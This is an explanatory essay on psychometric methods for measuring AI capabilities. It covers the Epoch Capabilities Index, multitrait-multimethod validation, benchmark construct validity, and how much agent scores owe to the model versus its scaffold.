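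The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each AI model a single number for its overall capability, without using the model's size. It uses the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which links benchmarks through the models tested on more than one of them. If some models were tested on benchmarks X and Y and others on Y and Z, their results on Y help place all three benchmarks on one scale. The original analysis covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks, with 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores.

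Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

This is the basic item response formula with a slope added, applied to a whole benchmark instead of a single item. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and each AI model has a capability. The table compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

| | WeirdML, slope 0.08 | ARC-AGI, slope 0.21 |
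|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its own level more sharply, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

The predictions would stay the same if every capability and every difficulty rose by ten points, or if the scale were stretched and the slopes reduced to match. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, then estimates a range of plausible values for every other model. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 0.1 and 0.9 to be included.

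The index fits well. In the original analysis, its single capability number explained an average of 81% of the variance for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% for those with more than 25. This does not show that AI models have only one ability. In the worked example with scale and noise, scale alone would explain 80% of the variance in every score, even though the abilities were unrelated. The Rosetta Stone paper says that one number cannot fully describe what an AI model can do, and that it uses one for simplicity.

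The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice, though the questions and answers would be the same. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get a low index despite being very capable in their own field.

A model's specific strengths appear as differences between its scores in particular fields and its overall score. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For the first two, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates capability using only that field's benchmarks. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. Because the method scales every field to match the general index, it cannot show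 whether mathematics is improving faster than software engineering over the long run.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that the difference has lasted through most generations of Anthropic's models. The shortfall in mathematics may be shrinking, since the math scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general scores. Even when the general level accounts for most of the variation, a buyer can use a profile like this to see where a model differs from others at about the same level. The profile doesn't show whether the difference comes from a distinct ability or from more training on one kind of task.

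### Four axes instead of one

A single scale works especially poorly when it includes people. Most people find the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. A single scale ranks tasks in one order of difficulty, so it cannot fit both patterns. Researchers therefore extended the index to four abilities in September 2026, and fitted groups of people alongside the AI models.

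In the extended version, each benchmark has four loadings, which can only be positive:

expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−(sum of loading × ability − difficulty)))

As before, c is the score expected from guessing. The model is compensatory because it sums the abilities, so strength in one can offset weakness in another. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark needs all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge.

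The researchers named each axis after the benchmarks that depended mostly on that axis and little on the others. The last column shows how the leading AI models compared with people in August 2026 in most runs of the calculation.

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Leading AI models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles, physical events in images | Above the average person, below experts |
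| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science, advanced mathematics | Above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | Software engineering, remote work, other long tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests of reading and common sense | No recent models tested |

Only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks had scores, or about six scores per test-taker. That is few for estimating four abilities, and many combinations of abilities and loadings fitted equally well. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation converged on two different sets of axes.

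The researchers therefore added two assumptions about order. The first was strict. For example, it required an expert to be at least as good as a skilled generalist on every ability, and a committee to be at least as good as one of its members. With that rule alone, the runs still disagreed about the axes. The second weakly favoured solutions in which each new release in a family, such as Claude Opus, improves on the last. All ten runs found the same four axes only when both assumptions were used. With three axes, the runs disagreed even with both assumptions.

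Even then, four of the ten runs reached a second solution. It used the same axes and described the scores equally well, but it placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller AI models differently. The leading AI models had probably passed the average person in fluid intelligence in the majority solution, but had not in the second. The comparison with people on this axis therefore depends partly on which solution a run finds.

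The extra axes improved predictions. For each version, the researchers estimated the log probability density it would give each score if that score were left out of the data, then added these up. The four-axis version's total beat the one-number index's by about 1,000, with a standard error of 33. It beat the total for the same four axes without the two assumptions by only about 107, so most of the improvement did not depend on them. The scores support more than one dimension, and the assumptions mainly determine which set of axes the calculation produces.

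The size of the gain is harder to interpret. Some of it may come from fitting people and AI models together, because a single number cannot represent their opposite strengths. The analysis also treated the same AI model at different reasoning-effort settings as separate test-takers. When it left out one score, a nearly identical version's score on the same benchmark could remain in the data and make the missing score easier to predict. Leaving out whole families of models would be a harder test.

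The assumption that each release tends to improve on the last also reintroduces the effect of overall scale. In models with few scores, it makes estimated abilities tend to rise together, whether or not the missing results would have shown that. The legacy axis has a related problem, because the eight benchmarks that define it most purely had no results for models released after mid-2024. A recent model's position on that axis therefore comes from assumptions about its family, and the axis may describe the age of the benchmarks more than a kind of ability.

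### How much the assumptions supply

In all these studies, overall level accounts for much but not all of the variation between AI models. The studies differ on what accounts for the rest. Ruan and colleagues found reasoning and programming, Jin and colleagues found following instructions and advanced mathematics, and Kearns's factors seem to follow difficulty as much as subject. The four-axis model separates abstract puzzles from science and from long tasks. Each list depends on which benchmarks the researchers had and how they handled scale, so none is good evidence that AI models have exactly those abilities.

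The best-supported contrast is between software or agentic work and mathematics or vision. The Rosetta Stone paper found that Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The same contrast appears in the second component, which Epoch AI called "Claudiness", and in the scores for separate fields. But all three analyses use Epoch AI's own collection of benchmark results and largely the same companies' models, so they do not confirm the contrast independently.

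The results are even more limited for the profiles that interest agent developers. The four-axis model puts all long tasks on one axis and has no axis for memory, planning or parallelisation.

Experiments can control for scale more directly, because a researcher can change one ability in a model and test the model before and after, while its size and original training stay the same. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned three models on roughly 500 examples of following instructions, and the models' scores on the hardest mathematics problems also rose. The researchers suggest that some apparent gains in mathematics after extra training may come from better instruction following rather than better mathematical reasoning.

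## Testing whether two scores measure different things

A reasoning test and a memory test may rank agents in the same order because agents that reason well also tend to remember well, or because both tests are multiple-choice and some agents are better at that format. A single correlation between the two tests can't separate these explanations. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) gave psychologists a way to separate them by measuring each ability in at least two formats and comparing all the correlations.

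### Two abilities in two formats

Campbell and Fiske treated every test as a combination of a trait, such as memory, and a method, such as multiple choice, because both affect the score. Their multitrait-multimethod matrix lists the correlation between every pair of tests. The table shows one for imaginary agents that took reasoning and memory tests, both as multiple-choice questions and as long tasks with tools. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

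| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Memory, multiple choice | Reasoning, long task | Memory, long task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, multiple choice | (0.80) | | | |
| Memory, multiple choice | 0.48 | (0.80) | | |
| Reasoning, long task | 0.64 | 0.32 | (0.80) | |
| Memory, long task | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.48 | (0.80) |

Campbell and Fiske set four conditions:

- Tests of the same ability should agree across formats, so the two correlations of 0.64 should be well above zero. This is convergent validity.
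- Those correlations should be higher than the ones between tests that share neither ability nor format (0.32).
- They should also be higher than the ones between different abilities in the same format (0.48).
- The abilities should relate to one another in the same pattern in every format. If reasoning is closer to planning than to memory in the multiple-choice tests, it should be in the long tasks too. Checking this takes at least three abilities.

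The last three conditions concern discriminant validity, which means that tests of different abilities agree less than tests of the same ability. Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed the second condition, even though it may seem obvious.

Agreement that comes from a shared format is called a method effect. In the table, sharing a format raises the correlation between reasoning and memory from 0.32 to 0.48, but the effect can be much larger. Suppose the correlations were 0.36 for the same ability in different formats, 0.62 for different abilities in the same format, and 0.18 when neither matched. A researcher with only the multiple-choice tests would see the 0.62 and might conclude that reasoning and memory are closely related, when most of the agreement came from the format.

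Campbell and Fiske found strong method effects throughout the psychology of their time. In one 1937 experiment, a researcher measured animals' drives with an activity wheel and an obstruction box. In the wheel, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87, about as strongly as each measure correlated with a repeat of itself (0.83 and 0.92). Hunger in the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger in the obstruction box.

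A test can also fail because its scores correlate too strongly with scores on tests of something else. In 1936 the psychologist R. L. Thorndike compared a test of social intelligence with a test of general mental alertness. Three parts of the social test correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, but they correlated at 0.29 to 0.40 with parts of the alertness test that used different kinds of question. The results therefore did not support treating social intelligence as a separate ability.

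Whether something counts as part of the ability or part of the method depends on what the tester wants to know. Campbell and Fiske rearranged Thorndike's results to treat memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the abilities, and social or abstract content as the method. Comprehension and vocabulary then showed some validity. Similarly, a tester measuring an agent's reasoning would treat skill with tools as part of the method, but a buyer might want a separate score for it.

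Psychologists later replaced the simple comparison of correlations with statistical models that estimate trait and method effects. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* reports that these models often fail to converge and that researchers disagree about how to specify them. It proposes returning to Campbell and Fiske's comparisons, but applying them to correlations between estimated traits instead of between raw scores.

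*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version for language models in which the methods are changes to the prompt, such as rewording or translating it. The paper limits this version to outputs whose meaning changes gradually, such as political opinions, and excludes logic, arithmetic and code, which makes it unsuitable for most tests of an agent's reasoning.

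### Correcting for unreliability

Random error lowers correlations, so two noisy tests of exactly the same ability will still disagree somewhat. For this reason, Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, define discriminant validity by the correlation that remains after correcting for measurement error. Two tests have it if that correlation is low enough for researchers to regard them as measuring different things. The usual correction is:

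corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Suppose reasoning and memory scores correlate at 0.80 and have reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.80. Correcting for measurement error raises the correlation to 0.80 / √(0.85 × 0.80), or about 0.97. The share of variance in each score that the other leaves unexplained falls from 36% to about 6%, so most of the apparent difference between the abilities was measurement error.

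The corrected correlation depends on which kind of reliability the tester uses. Running the same items again shows how much scores vary from run to run, but not how much they would change with different items. If both tests have a reliability of 0.95 across runs but 0.80 across sets of items, the corrected correlation is 0.84 with the first figure and 1.00 with the second. A tester who wants to generalise beyond the particular items needs the reliability across sets of items.

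The correction can produce a correlation above 1, which is impossible. With reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.80, an observed correlation of 0.80 becomes 1.03. This can happen by chance or because the errors in the two tests are related, which the formula assumes they are not. For example, if a search tool breaks down while some agents are taking both tests, those agents will score lower on both.

Small samples add a lot of uncertainty. With 30 unrelated agents, the 95% confidence interval for an observed correlation of 0.80 runs from 0.62 to 0.90. Correcting it with the original reliabilities gives an interval from 0.75 to above 1, so the two abilities could be clearly different or practically identical.

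Correcting for unreliability also does not remove method effects. In the matrix above, the corrected correlation between reasoning and memory is 0.60 within a format and 0.40 across formats. Dividing the correlation between different abilities across formats by the correlation for the same ability across formats gives a better estimate, 0.32 / 0.64, or 0.50. This calculation requires scores from both formats and assumes that the formats affect scores independently of each other and of the abilities.

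Rönkkö and Cho set no universal cutoff for the corrected correlation. They criticise researchers for treating discriminant validity as a yes-or-no matter, and they reject the idea that distinct constructs must be uncorrelated. Freiesleben's prediction that reasoning and emotional intelligence should be unrelated is therefore stricter than discriminant validity requires.

### How often benchmark developers check

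Few developers of AI benchmarks make such comparisons. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. They filtered 46,114 papers from 2018 to 2024 by keyword and with a language model, then had 29 experts read the remaining papers and answer a fixed set of questions about each.

| What the benchmark's paper did | Share of benchmarks |
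|---|---|
| Defined the concept it set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with benchmarks of similar concepts | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models | 16.0% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning that the concept had many possible definitions or no clear one. Only about four in ten benchmarks therefore had a definition that researchers widely accept. The 53.4% includes benchmarks with fairly modest evidence for construct validity, such as an explanation of why the tasks resemble real programming work, so it is not the share that passed a test like Campbell and Fiske's.

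When a benchmark treats its concept as a combination of several abilities, as 61.2% of the benchmarks did, Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each ability separately. Their example is GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems whose creators say the difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues suggest that one way to separate the two is to rate how much of each ability every problem requires, as Zhou and colleagues did in ADeLe.

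Bean and colleagues also warn that a test can require skills it isn't meant to measure. About a fifth of the benchmarks asked for answers in a structured format such as JSON, which is itself difficult for some models. They recommend testing that skill separately and allowing retries, so that a formatting mistake doesn't count as a failure of reasoning.

The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to these conferences, and its sample ends in 2024.

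### Reasoning and knowledge in 48 benchmarks

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, September 2026) is the largest direct test of whether benchmarks measure different concepts. It covers 53 models from 31 families, run on 56 benchmarks. The models ranged from open ones with half a billion parameters to commercial ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Seventeen benchmarks covered four capability concepts: reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation. The other 39 covered seven safety concepts, including bias, refusal of harmful requests, and over-refusal (refusing harmless ones).

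Desai and colleagues based these labels on the benchmarks' own descriptions and on the categories in HELM. They then dropped eight benchmarks. On four, the best model scored barely higher than the median one. The other four ranked models differently from HELM because of problems with answer format. The instructions for one of these, bAbI, called for a one-word reply, but 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two words, such as "west north". Forty-seven of the 53 models got all 52 wrong.

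Desai and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks. On average, the correlation was 0.29 higher between benchmarks of the same capability concept than between benchmarks of the same safety concept. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many of the correlations were close to zero or negative. Safety benchmarks with the same label may therefore measure different things.

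Benchmarks of the same capability agreed with each other, but they did not discriminate between capabilities. Apart from summarisation, two benchmarks of different capabilities agreed as well as two of the same capability, with an average difference in agreement of 0.00. Two tests labelled as reasoning tests could therefore not be expected to rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test.

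Summarisation may have stood apart because of how it was scored. Both summarisation benchmarks used ROUGE-2, which counts the word pairs that a summary shares with a reference text, and no other benchmark in the study did. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the two benchmarks shared both a trait (summarisation) and a method (ROUGE-2), so we can't tell from the result which one made them different.

### One ability or two

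Desai and colleagues also looked at individual answers on the 37 benchmarks whose items were marked either right or wrong. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted the basic item response formula twice, once with a single ability per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each benchmark.

They fitted both versions to 80% of the answers and used them to predict the other 20%, repeating this with ten random splits. The version with two abilities will always fit the first set of answers at least as well as the version with one, because it has more numbers to adjust. It will predict new answers better only if the benchmarks differ in a consistent way.

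The table shows how much the AUROC, the measure of prediction used for ADeLe, rose with two abilities.

| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain from two abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Separating reasoning from knowledge improved predictions slightly less than separating one reasoning benchmark from another. This agrees with the rank correlations. All the gains are small, partly because both versions also estimate each item's difficulty, which accounts for much of the predictive accuracy.

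Refusal and over-refusal had the largest gain of any two concepts, at 0.062. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly at accepting harmless ones, with an average correlation of −0.42. A single tendency towards caution could produce this pattern by raising one score and lowering the other. The one-ability formula can't represent such a tendency because it assumes that a higher ability raises both scores. For this reason, Desai and colleagues reversed the scores of the privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks before comparing them with capability benchmarks, but they describe no such reversal for over-refusal. Some of the gain may therefore come from the direction of the scoring.

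Even so, a correlation of −0.42 is far from the −1 we would see if the two scores perfectly measured opposite ends of a single tendency, so the two concepts are probably not just opposites. But refusal is a tendency rather than an ability, so the clearest separation in the study does little to support separate scores for reasoning, knowledge and memory.

### Format against concept

Desai and colleagues next asked whether sharing a scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than sharing a concept. They ran a regression on the correlations between the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. With three formats (multiple choice, short answers matched to a key, and free text graded by a language model), the coefficient was 0.28 for sharing a format and 0.14 for sharing a concept. When they reduced the formats to two, model-graded and all others, the format coefficient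 rose to 0.53 and the concept coefficient fell to −0.06.

The second comparison is limited because the refusal benchmarks differed from the others in format as well as in concept. All but one of them used a language model as the judge, and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks did. A large difference between refusal and the two capabilities would therefore look like an effect of format. The exception, a multiple-choice refusal test from the SG-Bench collection, grouped with other multiple-choice benchmarks rather than with the refusal ones. This does suggest an effect of format, but the evidence comes from only one benchmark.

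The judges could create agreement between scores. Psychologists have known since 1920 that people who rate someone highly on one quality tend to rate that person highly on others, which is known as the halo effect. Desai and colleagues partly checked for a similar effect by replacing the judge on four benchmarks, and the results hardly changed. One judge's biases are therefore unlikely to explain the agreement, but different language models may share the same biases.

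The bias benchmarks come closer to a full matrix, because several of them measure both gender and racial bias. If these were two distinct kinds of bias, two gender tests from different benchmarks should agree better than a gender test and a race test from the same benchmark. Instead, the tests from the same benchmark agreed better, by a wide margin of 0.72 on average. However, the gender and race parts of a benchmark usually share a definition of bias as well as a format, and definitions can differ greatly between benchmarks.

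### A bias test that tracks reasoning

BBQ is a benchmark of social bias in which many questions give too little information to answer. For example, a question might be "Maria and John go to the gym together. Which of them is strong?" The correct answer is that we can't tell. A model that picks John might be relying on a stereotype, or it might just reason badly.

Desai and colleagues tested whether the benchmark's accuracy score behaves more like a measure of reasoning than of bias:

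relabelling statistic = average correlation with reasoning benchmarks − average correlation with other bias benchmarks

They ignored the signs of the correlations, so a strong negative relation counted as much as a strong positive one. The statistic was 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.23, so BBQ accuracy was closer to reasoning. In a similar test, DecodingTrust-Fair, which asks models to predict people's incomes and compares the answers across groups, was closer to knowledge than to bias, by 0.14. As a check, they applied the method to OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. Its statistics for three capability concepts ranged from −0.62 to −0.52, so it kept its original label.

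BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Higher BBQ accuracy in a newer model could come from better reasoning, with no change in bias.

But the statistic compares only two labels, bias and reasoning. The bias benchmarks agreed poorly with one another, so BBQ could be closer to reasoning than to bias without correlating very strongly with reasoning. And since the study could not separate reasoning from knowledge, BBQ may reflect general capability rather than reasoning specifically. The result is good evidence against using BBQ accuracy alone as a measure of bias, but weaker evidence that it measures reasoning.

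### Single-turn tests and the general factor

When Desai and colleagues divided the models by release date, eight of nine main results appeared both in the 27 models from before October 2024 and in the 26 later ones. The ninth, the check on OR-Bench, had the same direction in both groups but was no longer statistically clear. Old, weak models therefore don't explain why reasoning and knowledge looked alike.

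The testing conditions may be part of the reason. Models usually had only five tokens for a multiple-choice answer and were told to reply with only a letter, so many couldn't write out their reasoning, even on logic problems from law school entrance exams. A reasoning test given this way may mostly measure what a model can answer immediately, which could make it more like a knowledge test. Refusals also affected some scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 666 of 1,000 questions about dangerous science, and each refusal counted as a wrong answer.

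All the tasks took a single turn, and the models did not use tools, recover from mistakes or carry information between sessions. None of the four capability concepts was memory, planning or parallelisation. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that separate reasoning and knowledge scores from short question-and-answer tests measure different things, but it does not show whether the abilities in an agent's profile are distinct.

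Desai and colleagues also did not remove the general factor before comparing concepts, which can make real distinctions hard to see. Suppose every benchmark correlates at 0.90 with the general factor, two reasoning benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.87, and a reasoning and a knowledge benchmark correlate at 0.83. Those last two correlations differ by only 0.04, but with the general factor held constant, the partial correlations are 0.32 and 0.11. The two reasoning benchmarks therefore share something that the knowledge benchmark mostly lacks. The researchers suggest this analysis for future work. It would need a larger sample, because it would magnify noise as well as real differences and many of the 53 models are related.

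For agents, a tester could build the matrix by giving the same agents reasoning and memory tests, each as short questions and as long tasks, all with the same scaffold. The short memory test might ask what preference a customer gave in an earlier session, while the long one might require the agent to act on that preference. If the two memory scores correlated more strongly with each other than with the reasoning scores, the tester would have evidence for scoring memory separately, which a single benchmark can't provide.

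### Why a high correlation doesn't prove that two abilities are one

People with long arms tend to have long legs, so the two lengths correlate strongly, but an injury can still affect one and not the other. Two abilities can also correlate strongly across agents even though one can change without the other. A correlation describes differences between the agents in a sample, and something else, such as scale, may have improved both abilities in all of them.

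The corrected correlation of 0.97 could also be lower among agents of similar general ability, as in the earlier example of the leading models. If the variance in general ability were a tenth as large and the specific parts varied as before, the correlation would fall to 0.76.

A new kind of agent, such as an old model with a much better memory store, can also break the pattern. Removing a component like the memory store and seeing which scores fall is a more direct test than any correlation.

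### Why a low correlation doesn't make either score valid

Two tests that assign scores at random will have a correlation close to zero, even though neither measures anything. Smaller amounts of noise can also make similar abilities look different. For example, if two scores have reliabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, an observed correlation of 0.20 becomes 0.82 after correcting for unreliability.

A reliable score can differ from other scores for reasons unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. The bAbI questions that needed two-word answers would consistently separate models that followed the instructions from those that did not. A researcher who looked only at correlations might have mistaken this difference for a special kind of reasoning. Tests that nearly every agent passes can cause a similar mistake, because their scores vary too little to correlate with anything else.

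Campbell and Fiske give three possible explanations for why two tests of the same ability disagree: neither test works, one of them measures something else, or the ability is not a single thing. Low correlations between two memory tests might mean, for example, that remembering a fact and acting on it are separate skills. Choosing between these explanations takes further tests and a theory of what memory should predict. Freiesleben quotes Borsboom's objection that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size", but replies that if an ability does cause the scores, the expected correlations should at least appear. Failing to find them is therefore stronger evidence against a test than finding them is for it.

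Campbell and Fiske add that nobody can show that a trait differs from every other trait. A memory test might measure something different from reasoning, yet its scores might still overlap almost completely with the ability to read long texts. The tester would not know until the same agents also took a test of reading long texts.

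## Separating the model from its scaffold

An agent's memory score may come mostly from its scaffold, the software around the model. If the scaffold saves every message and searches them automatically, the model only has to read what the search returns. A scaffold that sets out the steps of a task can also raise a planning score. More computing time can raise scores too, because it lets an agent check its work or try again.

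In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case from their benchmark, ComtradeBench. An agent has to download a set of trade records from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and subtotals, and submit the rest. But the standard scaffold did all of this itself. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

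The scoring also hid differences between models, because it checked the format of the submission and not the content of the records. An invented set of records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct set. When Zhang and colleagues left every decision to the model and checked the content of the records, eight models' scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two small open models. Changing only the scaffold or only the scoring was not enough to reveal these differences. The zeros are hard to interpret because the model also had to write out the whole set of records, so a weak model might have made good decisions but failed at the copying.

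Scaffolds matter most to memory when the context window is nearly full. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) kept the model and the coding tasks the same and tested a scaffold that shortens old results as space runs out. The scaffold brought large gains when space was tight but hardly changed scores on two standard coding benchmarks when there was plenty of space.

Using more tokens doesn't always raise a model's score. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites results for Claude Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the model scored 57.8% with a scaffold that used 3.9 million input tokens and 52.1% with one that used 256.9 million.

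### A formula with two abilities

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, split an agent's ability into a part for the model and a part for the scaffold:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty)))

They estimated these abilities for 74 models and 72 scaffolds from public results on four coding benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO, which tests how well agents speed up programs. Claude Opus 4.5 had an ability of 2.61, and the scaffolds Claude Code and Terminus 2 had abilities of −0.71 and −0.49. On a task of difficulty 2, the formula gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 47% chance of success with Claude Code and a 53% chance with Terminus 2.

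Ge and colleagues then predicted the results of new pairings, where the model and the scaffold each appeared in the data but never together. The table shows the AUROC of these predictions.

| Prediction based on | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Each task's average success rate | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Model and scaffold abilities | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| Ordinary IRT, fitted to all results including the new pairings | 0.949 | 0.935 |

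Separate ability scores for the model and the scaffold predict the results of new pairings almost as well as a formula that had access to the answers, but this doesn't establish that the two abilities combine by addition. In another test on SWE-bench Verified, adding them gave an AUROC of 0.939, while using only the larger or only the smaller each gave 0.937. These results barely distinguish a scaffold that adds to a model's ability from one that limits it.

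The estimates of scaffold ability are also uncertain, because 46 of the 72 scaffolds appeared only once. When a scaffold is paired with only one model, a good result could be due to either the scaffold or the model. Ge and colleagues note that scaffolds seen once with a strong model tend to get high estimates.

As a check, Ge and colleagues estimated model abilities using only the runs in which the developers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 had tested every model with the same scaffold, Terminus 2. These estimates correlated at 0.974 with those from the benchmark's full data. They caution that the full data contain only about three scaffolds per model, which may explain why the correlation is so high. With so few pairings, the formula can easily fit each agent's results. The Terminus 2 runs also contribute to both sets of estimates, so a stricter check would leave them out of the full data.

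The formula gives each model and each scaffold one number, so it doesn't produce a profile. A tester could estimate separate numbers for memory and planning, but would need results on both kinds of task from many models, each run with several scaffolds.

### Running the same models with different scaffolds

Public leaderboards contain whichever model-scaffold pairings developers submitted. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) instead tested three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, with each of two scaffolds. The study included more than 25,000 runs. Its test framework, Corral, covers eight scientific domains, with tasks such as simulating molecules and identifying unknown ions.

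The researchers also gave each model separate questions about the knowledge and the reasoning that each domain requires. They used item response theory to estimate both abilities in each domain from the answers, then used the estimates to predict success on the tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the domain and scope of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

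With only three models, though, effects attributed to the reasoning score could come from any other difference between the models. The researchers estimated that score from just 20 to 25 questions per domain.

The 1.5% figure comes from comparing two similar scaffolds. One was ReAct, in which the model writes its reasoning and tool calls as text, and the other used a structured format for the calls. Neither had a planner, a summariser or a memory search, and no agent kept anything from one task to the next. Neither scaffold repaired badly formatted output, which affected 41% of GPT-OSS-120B's runs. Ríos-García and colleagues acknowledge that their scores show what minimal scaffolds can achieve.

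They also tried giving agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. One or two steps improved results on routine tasks such as building a machine-learning model. On tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. This suggests that some weaknesses are hard to fix from outside the model, although giving an agent steps from an earlier run is different from giving it a planner.

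Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) found larger scaffold effects in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They did 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web navigation, science and customer service. Three of the benchmarks had usable results from two scaffolds. A specialised scaffold beat a general one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which involves reproducing published research, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified.

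The better scaffold on Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, depended on the model. Claude models did better with Browser-Use, and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct. Greater reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

Kapoor and colleagues had to discard one customer service scaffold because its prompt contained examples from the benchmark itself. A high score with that scaffold might have reflected leaked answers.

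### What an average effect can hide

Suppose model A scores 70 with one scaffold and 50 with another, while model B scores 50 and 70. Both models average 60, and so do both scaffolds. A comparison of averages would suggest that neither the model nor the scaffold matters, even though changing the scaffold moves each model's score by 20 points. *MedicalHarness* (2026) therefore divides the variation in scores into four parts: the model, the scaffold, the interaction between them, and differences between repeated runs.

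Scaffolds often have only a small average effect on scores. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests agents on organising scattered information, average scores differed by up to 27.2 points between models but only 1.3 between scaffolds. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that the range across models was 5.2 times as large as the range across scaffolds. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the task explained 32% of the variance in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. The scaffold had more influence on token use in that study, where one model used twice as many tokens per solved task under one scaffold as under another.

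Individual pairings of model and scaffold vary more. Claude Haiku 4.5's scores on *InfoOrgBench* differed by up to 5.3 points between scaffolds. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared changing the scaffold with repeating the same run, and found that changing the scaffold affected success for particular pairings, but in different directions for different models. It also cites a scaffold whose score rose from 19.1% to 73.4% when researchers connected it to the benchmark properly.

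All these figures are total scores, and a scaffold can change an agent's profile without changing its total. For example, the same model had nearly equal averages but different profiles with three of the memory systems that Hu and colleagues compared. The evidence that models matter more than scaffolds therefore doesn't show that a memory score is attributable to the model.

### Removing one part at a time

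A tester can find out what a component contributes by removing it and running the tests again. This compares an agent with an altered version of itself, so differences in model size or training can't explain the result, as they could in a correlation between agents. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) uses an agent designed so that researchers can switch off memory, reasoning and other components one at a time while keeping the rest as constant as possible.

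The scores in this table are invented.

| Version of the agent | Memory tasks | Planning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 80% | 80% |
| Memory store removed | 30% | 78% |
| Planner removed | 79% | 35% |

Removing the memory store lowers the memory score by 50 points and barely affects planning. This is a single dissociation, in which damage to one part harms one ability and spares another. It is limited evidence that the abilities are distinct, because the memory tasks might be more sensitive to any kind of damage.

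The last row rules out that explanation. Removing the planner harms planning but not memory, so the memory tasks can't be more fragile in general. Together, the two results form a double dissociation.

Neuropsychologists use the same reasoning about people with brain damage. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) describes the classic example. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and poor grammar but still understand others, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. Many researchers take this as evidence that the brain handles grammar and meaning separately.

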